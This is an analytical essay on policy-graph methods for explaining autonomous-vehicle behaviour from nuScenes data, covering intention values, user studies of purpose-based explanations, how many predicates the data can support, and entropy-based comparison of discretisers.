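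Montese and colleagues define thirteen desires. Nine are safe, such as keeping the lane, turning and approaching a stop sign, and four are unsafe. One unsafe desire, ignoring pedestrians at medium or high speed, is fulfilled by any action except braking while a pedestrian is ahead. A driver who sees that the pedestrian is walking away and drives on would fulfil it. "Desire" is too strong a word here, because the definition only describes an event and doesn't distinguish wanting the event from letting it happen.

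### The intention value

A car spends little of its time in any S_d, so desires alone would leave most of a drive unexplained. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore work out, for every state, how likely the car is to fulfil the desire later. They call this the intention value:

I_d(s) = Σ P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum runs over all paths p that start in s and end in a state of S_d. P(p) is the product of the edge probabilities P(s', a|s) along the path. When the desire allows several actions, P(a_d | s) becomes the total probability of the actions in A_d.

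In a small invented graph for the crosswalk desire, the car is moving in every state. Open has no crosswalk or pedestrian ahead, Crosswalk has only a crosswalk, and Both has a crosswalk with a pedestrian. Away means the car has left the area and the log ends. S_d contains only Both, and the desired action is Brake.

| State | Action | Next state and P(s', a\|s) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | GoStraight | Crosswalk 0.50, Away 0.50 |
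| Crosswalk | GoStraight | Both 0.40, Away 0.10 |
| Crosswalk | Gas | Both 0.20, Away 0.30 |
| Both | Brake | Both 0.50, Away 0.20 |
| Both | GoStraight | Both 0.20, Away 0.10 |

From Crosswalk, the car reaches Both with probability 0.6 and then brakes at once with probability 0.7, which contributes 0.42. It may instead drive on for one step, remain in Both and then brake, which adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.084. Each further step in Both adds a fifth of the previous amount, so the total is 0.525. The same method gives 0.875 for Both and 0.2625 for Open.

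A graph with loops has infinitely many paths, so the algorithm works backwards. It starts by giving each state in S_d its probability of the desired action, here 0.7 for Both. It then passes this amount to every state that can lead there, multiplied by the probability of the transition. Crosswalk receives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and Both receives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 from its own loop. The algorithm passes these amounts back in the same way, so Open receives 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21. It stops following a path once the amount to pass on is below a cut-off, usually 0.0001.

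The algorithm leaves out the loop from Both to itself through Brake, which has probability 0.5, because a car that takes it has already fulfilled the desire. Including paths that fulfil the desire midway would make the sum count the same drive several times. With the loop included, the result for Both would be 0.7 / (1 − 0.7) = 2.33, which is the expected number of braking steps rather than a probability. It can exceed 1 because a car may brake over several frames.

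The formula has no time limit. If Away led back to Open, as it would on a long drive, the car would sooner or later meet a pedestrian at a crosswalk and brake. Every state would then have an intention value of 1, even with the nearest crosswalk an hour away. The cut-off prevents this, but it acts as a time limit of varying length. It drops a path after eight steps, or four seconds of nuScenes driving, if each step has probability 0.3, and after 88 steps, or 44 seconds, if each step has probability 0.9. In a large graph with many branches, the discarded paths could add up to a considerable probability, so the intention value depends partly on the cut-off, which has nothing to do with the driver.

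### Answering "what", "how" and "why"

An intention value of 0.03 is too low to count as a reason, so the person who asks sets a commitment threshold, C, and the program attributes an intention only where I_d(s) is at least C. With a higher C, the attributed intentions are fulfilled more often, but more of the behaviour goes unexplained. Montese and colleagues use 0.5. At that threshold, the program attributes the crosswalk intention in Both and Crosswalk in the small graph, but not in Open. Raising C to 0.6 would also remove it from Crosswalk.

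To answer "What do you intend to do in state s?", the program lists every desire whose value is at least C, along with that value. In Crosswalk, it would reply that the car intends to brake for a pedestrian, with probability 0.525, although there is no pedestrian ahead in that state. The driver may not have thought of one yet, and the value is above one half largely because pedestrians often appear at this crosswalk.

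Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, recognises that the intention value combines what the agent chooses, P(a|s), with what the surroundings allow, P(s'|a,s), so a high value can come from either. Montese proposes also computing a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action with the desire in mind. In the small graph, a car that always went straight in Crosswalk and always braked in Both would reach 0.8 from Crosswalk. The car's choices account for the gap between 0.525 and 0.8, and the surroundings account for the gap between 0.8 and 1. This would be an improvement, although a driver who brakes whenever someone steps out may still not have planned to do so beforehand.

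Two algorithms can answer "How do you plan to fulfil the desire?" The simpler one moves repeatedly to the successor with the highest intention value and reports the actions and the predicates that change. From Open it would return GoStraight, then GoStraight or Gas, then Brake. It cannot choose between GoStraight and Gas because both can lead to Both, and it ignores how likely each is to do so, so a plan could include a transition that occurred once in a thousand steps. The other algorithm draws successors at random according to their probabilities and sorts the resulting paths into successes and failures. A path fails if its intention value falls below C and succeeds if it reaches S_d, even if the car does not then perform the action. About 60 percent of the paths from Crosswalk would therefore succeed, although only 52.5 percent end in braking.

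For "Why would you do action a in state s?", the program calculates how much the action is expected to raise the intention value:

Δ = Σ P(s'|a,s) · I_d(s') − I_d(s)

In Crosswalk, GoStraight leads to Both 80 percent of the time, so Δ = 0.8 × 0.875 − 0.525 = 0.175. The program's explanation is that the car goes straight to further the crosswalk desire. For Gas, Δ is −0.175, but the program can still explain the action as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of raising the value to 0.875. Taken literally, that explanation means the car accelerates towards a crosswalk to get a chance to brake for someone. If no desire reaches C in the state, or none of these figures is good enough for the person asking, the action counts as unintentional.

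Outside S_d, a state's intention value is the average over the actions the car takes there, weighted by how often it takes each one. If the car always takes the same action in a state, Δ is therefore zero, apart from small errors caused by the cut-off. An action can have a positive Δ only if the car sometimes does something worse in the same state. As a result, the car's most consistent habits, which ought to be the easiest to explain, never count as furthering a desire on average, and the program has to describe them as gambles.

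*Policy Graphs and Intention* gives an example from the cooking game Overcooked, in which an agent stands in front of a pot of finished soup with a dish in its hands. The agent's intention value for serving is 0.505. The program outputs an explanation that picking up the soup raises this value by 0.08, along with a plan to pick up the soup, move right, move down and deliver. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute the low starting value to the partner, who is near the plates and may be about to serve instead. The cut-off presumably matters too, since an agent that gives way once can still deliver soup later in the game.

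Questions about actions the car did not take are harder. The program can explain both the action the car took and the alternative, then compare the explanations, but only if the car sometimes took the alternative in that state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that a proper answer needs a causal model, because observed frequencies alone cannot show what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

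### Do people prefer purposes?

Montese and colleagues justify their focus on purposes with a study of how people explain driving, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). In the first of the study's two stages, 54 people each watched seven of fourteen short animated traffic scenes, shown from above, and explained a blue car's behaviour in their own words in response to four prompts. The prompts asked for a plain description, why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal (the purpose prompt), how the scene had influenced the car (mechanistic), and what changes to the scene would make it act differently (counterfactual). Half of the participants read that the car was self-driving.

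In the second stage, 382 other people rated 986 of these explanations, excluding the plain descriptions, on five-point scales. Each explanation received five to seven ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the scores for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one measure of quality.

Answers to the purpose and mechanistic prompts scored higher than counterfactual ones by similar amounts, with regression coefficients of 0.09 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.13) and 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) respectively. The raters' judgements of content give better evidence for the value of purposes. Whatever the prompt, raters gave higher scores to explanations they thought were more about the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this predicted the scores better than mentions of other road users, the road layout or traffic laws. People also mentioned purposes without being asked, with 38 percent of the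 plain descriptions containing phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". It made no detectable difference whether the writer believed a person or a computer was driving.

The study's results are somewhat weaker than Montese and colleagues suggest when they cite it as showing that purpose-oriented explanations satisfy people most. It found a correlation between perceived purpose and quality, and raters may find purposes in explanations they already like. A rule such as "I brake when a pedestrian and a crosswalk are ahead" is closest to a mechanistic explanation, and nothing in the study justifies replacing it with a purpose. An explanation can also include both, and 73 percent of those rated combined at least two modes. Montese and colleagues hope to increase trust, but the effect on trust was weak. The coefficient for the purpose prompt was 0.04, and its interval included zero.

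Gyevnar and colleagues recruited only in the United States and measured people's opinions, not whether explanations that give a purpose help people predict what a vehicle will do. They also warn that a company could use such language after an accident to draw attention away from the car's designers. Every explanation in the study was written by a person who had just watched the scene, whereas a policy-graph program fills in a template. One of the published Overcooked answers reads "for the purpose of furthering desire_to_service", followed by a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. Passengers may like an explanation in that form less than "to let the pedestrians cross".

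No user study of policy-graph explanations of driving appears to have been published. Montese and colleagues list a study of how the explanations affect non-experts' trust as future work, but Montese's 2026 outline of further research doesn't mention it. The nearest evidence is about teams of software agents. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports one study of policy summaries with 20 people and another of answers to questions with 21, all recruited through university mailing lists. The summaries helped participants answer questions about how the agents coordinated their tasks. A similar test for driving could show people a policy-graph explanation and ask them what the car will do next.

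## How many predicates can the data support?

Each extra predicate leaves fewer frames for estimating each probability in a policy graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that a more detailed description lets people ask about more things, but more specific states occur less often in the log. Montese tried six discretisers on the same recordings, so the thesis contains enough figures to work out how much the extra predicates reduce the data for each state.

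### Six discretisers on the same frames

D0a and D0b use the eight predicates Montese expected to be most informative: Velocity, Steering, LanePosition, NextIntersection, StopAreaNearby, CrosswalkNearby, TrafficLightNearby and ObjectsNearby. D1a and D1b add PedestrianNearby, TwoWheelNearby and BlockProgress. D2a and D2b also have IdleTime, which records how long the car has been stationary (0, 1–4 or 5+). Velocity is either Stopped or Moving in the "a" versions and has four speed levels in the "b" versions.

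The number of possible states is the product of the number of values each predicate can take. For D0a, in the order above, that is 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 3,072. Using four speed levels instead of two doubles the total. The three predicates that D1 adds have two, two and five values, so they multiply it by 20. IdleTime multiplies it by another 3.

| Discretiser | Predicates | Possible states | States that occur | Edges | Frames per state | Steps per edge |
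|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0a | 8 | 3,072 | 562 | 4,096 | 59 | 7.9 |
| D0b | 8 | 6,144 | 936 | 5,901 | 36 | 5.5 |
| D1a | 11 | 61,440 | 1,389 | 7,722 | 24 | 4.2 |
| D1b | 11 | 122,880 | 2,153 | 10,285 | 15 | 3.2 |
| D2a | 12 | 184,320 | 1,678 | 8,122 | 20 | 4.0 |
| D2b | 12 | 368,640 | 2,442 | 10,685 | 14 | 3.0 |

These totals count Intersection as a fifth value of BlockProgress. Montese's own table of values omits it, although several desires depend on it.

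The last two columns are averages. The total of 33,351 frames comes from Montese's counts for TwoWheelNearby, which is No in 31,568 frames and Yes in 1,783. *An Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Autonomous Driving Data* (2020) gives 34,149 frames for the 850 annotated scenes. At the same average length, 830 scenes would have 33,346 frames, which agrees well with Montese's total. The last frame of each scene has no successor, so the log contains 32,521 steps from one frame to the next.

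Only 18 percent of D0a's possible states occur, and 0.7 percent of D2b's. Some of the others are impossible, or at least impossible in these recordings. IdleTime is always 0 while the car is moving. The car never left the drivable area, so BlockProgress is never None. Montese also reports that no node has StopAreaNearby = Yield, because the maps contain just three yield signs (although one illustration in the thesis shows a frame with that value). Excluding all these states still leaves 110,592 possible states for D2b, about 45 times as many as occur in the log.

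Separate versions of PedestrianNearby, TwoWheelNearby and ObjectsNearby for each of the other five cameras would have added fifteen yes-or-no predicates and multiplied the number of possible states by 32,768. D1b would then have had about four billion possible states.

### How uncertain the probabilities are

Suppose a driver takes an action with probability p in some state, and the log contains n independent visits to that state. The proportion in the log will typically differ from p by about one standard error:

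SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.065 with D0a's average of 59 visits and 0.134 with D2b's average of 14. The true value lies within two standard errors of the observed one about 95 percent of the time. So if the car brakes in half of its 14 visits to a state, its true braking rate there could be anything from about a quarter to about three quarters.

The edge probabilities are even less certain. An average D2b edge accounts for three of its state's 14 visits, which gives a probability of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11, half the size of the estimate. An average D0a edge accounts for 8 of 59, which gives 0.14 with a standard error of 0.04. An intention value that depended on a single path of three average D2b edges would have a standard error almost as large as the value. In practice many paths contribute, and some of the errors cancel. But Montese and colleagues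 print intention values to three decimal places with no margin of error, so readers cannot tell whether a value is based on hundreds of frames or only three.

Most states also have fewer frames than the average. Montese cites an estimate that about 73 percent of the nuScenes scenes are straightforward driving, so a small number of states, such as driving straight in lane with nothing nearby, must account for a large share of the frames. The thesis doesn't give the distribution, but in a hypothetical case where 100 of D2b's states held 70 percent of the frames, the other 2,342 would average little more than four frames each. The standard error for p = 0.5 would then be about 0.25.

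### Frames that repeat each other

The formula assumes independent visits, but frames half a second apart are far from independent. A car waiting at a red light produces many frames with the same state and action. Montese finds that cars standing at a traffic light remain idle in 97.5 percent of steps, so a thousand such steps would include only about 25 that the analyst could use to learn when drivers set off.

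Two fragments of the D2 graphs show how the average number of visits per state can mislead. Each fragment has three states disconnected from the rest of the graph, and Montese traces them to cars that stood at a traffic light for an entire scene. If IdleTime counts frames and each fragment came from one scene, its three states have about 1, 4 and 35 visits. Their average of 13 is close to that of D2b as a whole, even though all 40 frames come from one driver waiting at one light.

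Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose a state's 14 visits consist of two runs of seven frames, with a correlation of 0.5 within each run. The 14 visits then count as 14 / 4 = 3.5 independent visits, and the standard error for p = 0.5 doubles from 0.13 to 0.27. Even separate scenes are not fully independent, because many come from the same drives, with the same driver and streets.

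A simple safeguard would be to report the number of different scenes behind each probability as well as the number of frames. An analyst could also estimate the uncertainty by drawing 830 scenes at random with replacement, rebuilding the graph, and repeating this several hundred times. The spread of the resulting probabilities would account for repetition within scenes.

### Desires that rest on a few seconds of driving

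A desire usually covers many states, so its probabilities are estimated from more data than those of any one state. Montese finds the car in a position to turn left at an intersection in 4.7 percent of frames (about 1,570) and to turn right in 5.5 percent (about 1,830). These are enough frames to estimate a proportion fairly precisely, even after a generous allowance for repetition.

Montese defines three desires for waiting at a stop sign, and the car is in a position to fulfil each of them in at most 0.1 percent of frames. That is about 33 frames, or 17 seconds of driving, less than one scene. Since a waiting car usually stays for several seconds, these frames may come from only a few cars.

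Montese nevertheless interprets the percentages. Cars that had just stopped at the sign stayed idle in 87.5 percent of frames, and Montese suggests that rolling stops may explain the rest. The figure was 66.7 percent with an object ahead and 100 percent with a pedestrian nearby, which Montese describes as consistent behaviour. The thesis gives no counts, but 87.5 percent could be 7 frames out of 8, and 66.7 percent could be 2 out of 3. Even a 100 percent result from 33 independent frames would be compatible with drivers moving off 9 percent of the time.

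Small counts also influenced the choice of predicates. Montese introduced IdleTime because cars at a stop sign with a clear road ahead set off in only 25.6 percent of frames, which seemed too few. Excluding cars that had just stopped raised this to 35.5 percent, which Montese presents as an example of repeated refinement improving a graph. But this desire also occurs in about 0.1 percent of frames. Each percentage has a standard error of about 8 to 10 points, so the improvement is hardly larger than the uncertainty. IdleTime is a sensible idea, since drivers need a moment to look around, but these frames are weak evidence for it.

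Splitting the data by conditions has the same effect as adding a predicate. Montese and colleagues build separate graphs for day and night and for rainy and dry scenes. Only 99 of the 830 scenes take place at night, which leaves about 4,000 frames for the night graph. A situation that occurs 0.1 percent of the time would appear in about four of those frames.

### Why the number of states grows slowly

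D1b has twenty times as many possible states as D0b, but only 2.3 times as many occur. A predicate can split a state only if its value varies among that state's frames. TwoWheelNearby is No in 95 percent of all frames, so it leaves many D0b states whole. IdleTime can split only the states in which the car is stopped. Those states are the same with two speed levels as with four, so IdleTime adds exactly 289 states and 400 edges in both versions. The log's 33,351 frames can contain at most 33,351 different states, however many predicates there are.

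The number of possible states is therefore a poor guide to the size of the graph. In Montese's first version, which had no distance limit for pedestrians and objects, D0b had 785 states and D1b had 2,555. With the limit, D0b grew to 936 and D1b shrank to 2,153, although the possible combinations were the same. This is probably because ObjectsNearby, which had been mostly Yes, became more mixed, which splits more states. PedestrianNearby became less mixed, changing from a fairly even division to mostly No.

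A new predicate can require much more data even when it adds few states. For example, suppose a D0b state has 36 visits, two of them with a cyclist ahead. TwoWheelNearby, added because of cyclists, splits it into a state with 34 visits and one with 2. The average is a tolerable 18, but this leaves only two frames for estimating the probabilities of ten actions near a cyclist. Bringing the cyclist state up to 36 visits would take 18 times as much driving, although the number of states only doubled.

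Montese writes that the density of the graph increases with the complexity of the discretiser, but the accompanying table shows it falling, from 0.0145 for D0a to 0.0017 for D1b. The final graphs follow the same pattern, with 0.013 for D0a and 0.002 for D2b. Density is the number of edges divided by the number of ordered pairs of different states:

D = |E| / (|V| (|V| − 1))

From D0a to D2b the number of pairs grows almost nineteenfold and the number of edges only 2.6 times, so density has to fall.

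Montese is still right to conclude, in the same passage, that there is too little data for the more complex graphs to generalise well. The number of edges per state is more direct evidence for this, falling from 7.3 for D0a to 4.4 for D2b. Part of that fall may be real, because a more specific situation has fewer plausible continuations. But a state visited only twice can have at most two outgoing edges, so limited data can also lower the number.

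### States that are missing from the log

A state may be missing because it is impossible or because nobody happened to record it. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of observations so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. To see why this works, we can remove one frame at random from the log and treat it as the next observation. It would be new only if its state occurred nowhere else, and the chance of picking such a frame is N₁ / N.

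Montese doesn't report N₁ for any of the graphs. If, say, 800 of D2b's 2,442 states occurred only once, about 2.4 percent of new frames would fall into unknown states, or about one frame per 20-second scene.

It is better to count states by scene than by frame, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. A car that waits for 35 frames would make its state look common in a count by frame, even if that state occurred in only one scene. The expected number of new states in one more scene is approximately the number of states that occur in exactly one scene, divided by the number of scenes. If 1,200 states occurred in only one scene each, the next scene would add about 1.4 new states. Anyone with the data and the code could compute these numbers in a few minutes.

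Each edge was a new transition when it first occurred, so the published totals show how often new transitions appeared on average. D2b has 10,685 edges from 32,521 steps, so about one step in three was a transition that the graph did not yet contain. For D0a, it was one in eight. The rate must have been highest at the start, when every transition was new, so another drive would produce new transitions at a lower rate than these averages.

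Montese built one graph with D0b from 518 clear daytime scenes and tested it on 58 others. The score for a scene is the sum of −log P over its actions. Because −log 0 is infinite, Montese suggests assigning a tiny probability, such as 0.00001, to unseen actions, meaning those the graph does not record for the current state. With that value and natural logarithms, each unseen action adds 11.5 to the score. The average scene scored 77.8, so on average no more than seven of its 39 or so actions can have been unseen, and probably far fewer were. This is encouraging for D0b, but the thesis reports no such test for the discretisers with eleven or twelve predicates, where unseen states are a greater problem.

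### How other researchers measure coverage

People who test autonomous vehicles face a similar question, because a set of test scenes is useful only if it contains the situations that matter. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, turn each traffic scene into a graph of road users, with edges for relations such as following or oncoming. They define 18 typical patterns by hand and search for them in 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset recorded in six US cities, and in 2,050 scenes they generated in the CARLA simulator.

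The patterns covered 62 percent of the graph nodes, which leaves more than a third of the road users outside the vocabulary. The real and simulated collections also differed greatly. Cut-outs at intersections, in which a vehicle moves out of the lane and exposes the one ahead of it, appeared in 8.2 percent of the real scenes (about 1,400) and 0.3 percent of the simulated ones (six). The simulated collection therefore provides almost no evidence of how a vehicle handles these cut-outs, even though it contains the pattern.

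Mühlenstädt and Bause also compare how often patterns occur together, which is closer to how predicates combine into states. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2 percent of the real scenes and 1.8 percent of the simulated ones. This result is harder to assess because overtaking is not among the 18 patterns they list.

They also found gaps inside well-covered patterns. In scenes with a vehicle ahead and another in a neighbouring lane, the simulated data had very few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. Montese's speed levels would put that whole range under High. Counting the data for each discrete state can therefore miss gaps within the range that state covers.

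*What Did I Learn?* (2025) measures how well driving data covers a set of symbolic situations, using a parameter n for the number of examples that counts as enough. The data are about 120 hours of driving from each of Boston and Singapore in nuPlan, a larger dataset from the publishers of nuScenes. Coverage falls as n rises. The study sets n to the average number of examples per combination of situations, which shows which combinations are rare compared with the others but not whether the average is enough. The standard error is a better basis for choosing n. Estimating an action probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 independent examples, while a standard error of 0.1 takes 25.

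*What Did I Learn?* also counts the situations its vocabulary could not describe, with 1,618 marked "Unknown" in Boston and 5,457 in Singapore. Montese's discretisers have no such category. They assign a value to every predicate in every frame, so an unusual event appears as a row of No and None, and nobody reading the graph would know it had happened.

Counting alone does not show whether an abstraction makes the right distinctions. *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) tests this against failures. It converts camera images into scene graphs, which represent the objects in a scene and their spatial relations, and uses them to measure how far a dataset covers a test specification. In simulation, the method was better than existing techniques at separating the kinds of input that cause failures. The paper reports both potential and shortcomings on open datasets.

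*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) uses scene graphs to find driving scenarios in video recorded from a vehicle. It relies on an existing program, RoadScene2Vec, and notes that few open-source tools are easy to use for this purpose, because what matters in a scene depends on the task. An analyst could use such a search to count the pedestrians or cyclists a dataset contains in a given situation before adding a predicate for them.

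### What an analyst can do about it

One remedy is to treat an unknown state like the most similar known one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure similarity as Hayes and Shah do, by counting the predicates that differ. They acknowledge that borrowing data from similar states reduces reliability somewhat, and suggest that a distance measure that accounts for what the predicates mean could work better.

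For driving, the distance between states would have to weight some predicates more than others. A simple count of differing predicates treats the difference between Stopped and High as equal to the difference between Low and Medium, or to the presence of a pedestrian. With D1b, every state has 23 possible neighbours that differ in one predicate, so ties are likely. Suppose the car approaches a crosswalk at high speed with both a pedestrian and a cyclist ahead, and the log has no such state. The known neighbours will tend to lack either the cyclist or the pedestrian, because those states are more common. If the program picks the state without the pedestrian, it will predict the behaviour of drivers who had no pedestrian to brake for. Weights could prevent this, for example by allowing the program to change BlockProgress but never PedestrianNearby, but someone would have to justify them.

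Merging values is more transparent. Reducing the four speed levels to two cuts the number of states from 2,442 in D2b to 1,678 in D2a and raises the average visits per state from 14 to 20, but a car creeping towards a crosswalk then has the same speed value as one doing 40 km/h. Combining PedestrianNearby and TwoWheelNearby into one predicate for vulnerable road users would lose less information, because few frames contain a cyclist or motorcyclist. Deleting Yield would reduce the number of possible states by a quarter but would not raise the average, because no frames would move to a different state.

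An analyst can also keep the detailed states and adjust each one's estimates toward those of a coarser state that contains it. Suppose drivers braked in all three visits to a detailed state and in 40 of 60 visits to the coarser one. Adding six imaginary visits at the coarser rate gives an estimated braking rate of (3 + 4) / (3 + 6) = 0.78, which is more cautious than 1. The imaginary visits matter less as real ones accumulate. Statisticians have long used this kind of smoothing, and it would suit policy graphs well, although the choice of six is a judgement.

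Montese and colleagues chose eleven predicates for the 2025 paper, partly to keep the state space small enough that new observations would match states already in the graph. They list the dataset's limited size as a weakness of the work. Eleven predicates seems defensible for broad statements, such as how often drivers keep their lane or complete a turn, because these pool hundreds or thousands of frames. For statements about single states, even the eight predicates of D0a are near the limit of what nuScenes can support, and for rare situations they exceed it.

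More data would help most. Montese proposes nuPlan and gives its size as 1,500 hours. At two frames per second, that is 10.8 million frames, over 300 times as many as in the present graphs. A state visited three times in the present graphs would be visited nearly a thousand times in nuPlan if it were equally common there. It might not be, because the publishers of nuScenes chose its scenes by hand for their interest. nuPlan also records traffic light status, so TrafficLightNearby = Yes could be replaced with Red, Yellow and Green. That would double the number of possible states again, which so much data could easily support.

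Rare situations would still require long recordings. Collecting 100 frames of something that takes up 0.1 percent of driving time requires about 14 hours of recordings. If each encounter lasts ten frames and counts as only one independent observation, collecting 100 independent observations requires 140 hours. A situation ten times rarer would require 1,400 hours, nearly the whole of nuPlan.

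## How can one tell whether one set of predicates is better than another?

Montese compares the six discretisers by entropy and by intention scores. Entropy measures how uncertain the next action and the next state are, given the current state. The intention scores measure how much of the driving the program can attribute to some intention, and how likely the car is to fulfil that intention. The two methods give different best discretisers, and neither is reliable without a test on new driving.

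### Entropy

One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A choice among ten equally likely actions has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Action entropy is the uncertainty about what the car does in state s:

H_a(s) = −Σ P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s)

World entropy is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who also knows the action, averaged over the actions:

H_w(s) = −Σ_a P(a|s) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) log₂ P(s'|s,a)

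Their sum is the total entropy, the uncertainty about the action and the next state together. To score a whole graph, Montese averages each measure over all states, weighted by P(s).

In the forty-step log used earlier, a car in the state Approach brakes with probability 0.8 and goes straight with probability 0.2, which gives an action entropy of 0.72 bits. The next state has 1.5 bits of uncertainty after braking and 1 bit after going straight, so the world entropy is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 bits.

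These are Montese's final results for nuScenes, together with the intention scores for all desires at a commitment threshold of 0.5:

| Discretiser | Action entropy | World entropy | Total entropy | Attributed intention | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0a | 1.54 | 1.06 | 2.60 | 69.5% | 95.2% |
| D0b | 1.48 | 1.11 | 2.58 | 69.9% | 95.2% |
| D1a | 1.44 | 1.33 | 2.77 | 80.5% | 95.0% |
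| D1b | 1.34 | 1.28 | 2.62 | 80.9% | 95.2% |
| D2a | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.78 | 80.8% | 95.1% |
| D2b | 1.33 | 1.30 | 2.63 | 81.2% | 95.2% |

From D0a to D2b, action entropy falls from 1.54 to 1.33 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely actions instead of 2.9. World entropy rises from 1.06 to 1.30 bits, because more detailed states have more possible successors. The two changes nearly cancel out. D0b has the lowest total, but it is only 0.02 bits below D0a and 0.05 below D2b.

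The fall in action entropy is weaker evidence than it looks, because splitting states can never raise this measure on the data that built the graph. Suppose a car brakes in 5 of its 10 visits to a state, so the state's action entropy is 1 bit. We could toss a coin for each visit and add the result as a predicate. If the coin splits the visits into two groups of five, and the car brakes three times in one group and twice in the other, each group has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the measure falls even though the predicate is meaningless.

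The effect appears in the results of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, who built graphs for an agent that plays Overcooked by choosing among six actions at random. The agent's true action entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits whichever predicates are used, yet in one kitchen layout the measured entropy fell from 2.57 bits with the simplest discretiser to 2.54 with the most detailed one. They had 1,500 games of up to 400 steps each, far more data than nuScenes provides.

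In the extreme case, a state seen once has zero entropy, because its only recorded continuation has probability 1. A discretiser that gave every frame its own state would therefore get a perfect total of zero, but its graph couldn't predict anything. The Miller–Madow correction for this bias adds about (edges − states) / (2N ln 2) bits to a policy graph's total entropy, where N is the number of steps in the log. With the graph sizes given earlier, it raises D0a to 2.68 bits, D0b to 2.69 and D2b to 2.81, so D0b loses its narrow lead. The formula assumes independent steps, so the real bias is probably larger, especially for the detailed graphs.

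World entropy has a different problem, because each discretiser has to predict something different. It's easier to forecast whether it will rain tomorrow than how many millimetres will fall, but that doesn't make the yes-or-no forecast more useful. D2b, unlike D0b, has to predict whether a pedestrian or cyclist will be ahead. A graph with a single node would have a world entropy of zero, since the next state would always be the same. Its total entropy would be at most 3.32 bits, not far above the totals for the real graphs, even though it would contain no information about when the car does anything.

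### When entropy picks the wrong discretiser

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use an invented traffic light to show another weakness. The light is red 50 percent of the time, yellow 45 percent and green 5 percent, whatever the agent does. The agent can go up, down, left or right. It gets a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red, and nothing else affects its reward. The agent follows an optimal policy in which it goes up on green, goes left on yellow, and picks left, down or right at random on red.

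Suppose a discretiser can distinguish only two states. A good one separates green from the other colours, so its graph contains the one decision that earns a reward. A bad one separates red instead, which groups green with yellow, and an agent that followed its graph would go up only a tenth of the time when the light was green.

| Discretiser | State | Share of time | Action probabilities | Action entropy |
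|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Green | 0.05 | Up 1 | 0 |
| Good | Red or yellow | 0.95 | Left 0.65, down 0.175, right 0.175 | 1.29 |
| Bad | Red | 0.50 | Left, down and right 0.33 each | 1.58 |
| Bad | Yellow or green | 0.50 | Left 0.9, up 0.1 | 0.47 |

The weighted averages are 1.22 bits for the good discretiser and 1.03 for the bad one, so the bad one scores better on action entropy. (Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues print 0.89 and 0.71. These match the values computed with natural logarithms, except that 0.89 omits the weight of 0.95.) Most of the uncertainty comes from the agent's choices on red, where left, down and right are equally good. The decision on green has little effect on the average because green is rare.

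Total entropy ranks the two discretisers correctly in this example, at 1.51 for the good one and 2.03 for the bad one. The good discretiser's world entropy is only 0.29 bits, against 1 bit for the bad one, because its next state is nearly always "red or yellow". But its total is lower only because green is rare, which makes the next state easy to predict and has nothing to do with the reward for going up.

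The same is true of driving. Most of the choices in a driving log make little difference, such as whether to speed up slightly on an empty road, so a choice that matters a great deal, such as whether to brake for a pedestrian, contributes little to the average.

Some researchers give every state equal weight instead. This would help with the traffic light, but in a nuScenes graph it would give more influence to rarely visited states, whose entropies are artificially low. Another idea is to look only at critical states, meaning those with low action entropy. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that this would miss the red-light state, where the agent's action is uncertain but the agent must never go up.

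### Intention scores

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues designed the intention scores to reflect what matters to the person asking. The attributed intention probability is the share of time the car spends in states where at least one desire has an intention value above the commitment threshold C. The expected intention probability is the average of the highest intention value in each of those states, weighted by time. Montese treats the two scores as measures of interpretability and reliability.

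At C = 0.5, the program can attribute an intention 69.5 percent of the time with D0a and 81.2 percent with D2b. Nearly all of the gain, about 11 percentage points, comes with the step from D0 to D1, which adds PedestrianNearby, TwoWheelNearby and BlockProgress. Adding IdleTime after that gains only 0.3 points, or about 100 frames. BlockProgress is probably the cause of the larger gain. Montese defines turning at an intersection with BlockProgress = Intersection, so the D0 discretisers cannot express it properly, and the car is in a position to turn in about 10 percent of frames, which is close to the size of the gain. If this is right, D1 scores higher mainly because it can express more of the desires on Montese's list.

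The expected intention probability is between 95.0 and 95.2 percent for all six discretisers, so it gives no help in choosing between them.

Both scores depend on C, so Montese plots one against the other as C changes and prefers the discretiser with the largest area under the curve. D1b and D2b perform best by this measure, although the thesis does not report the areas. The method resembles comparing classifiers by their ROC curves, but a ROC curve requires known correct answers, and the nuScenes drivers' intentions are unknown.

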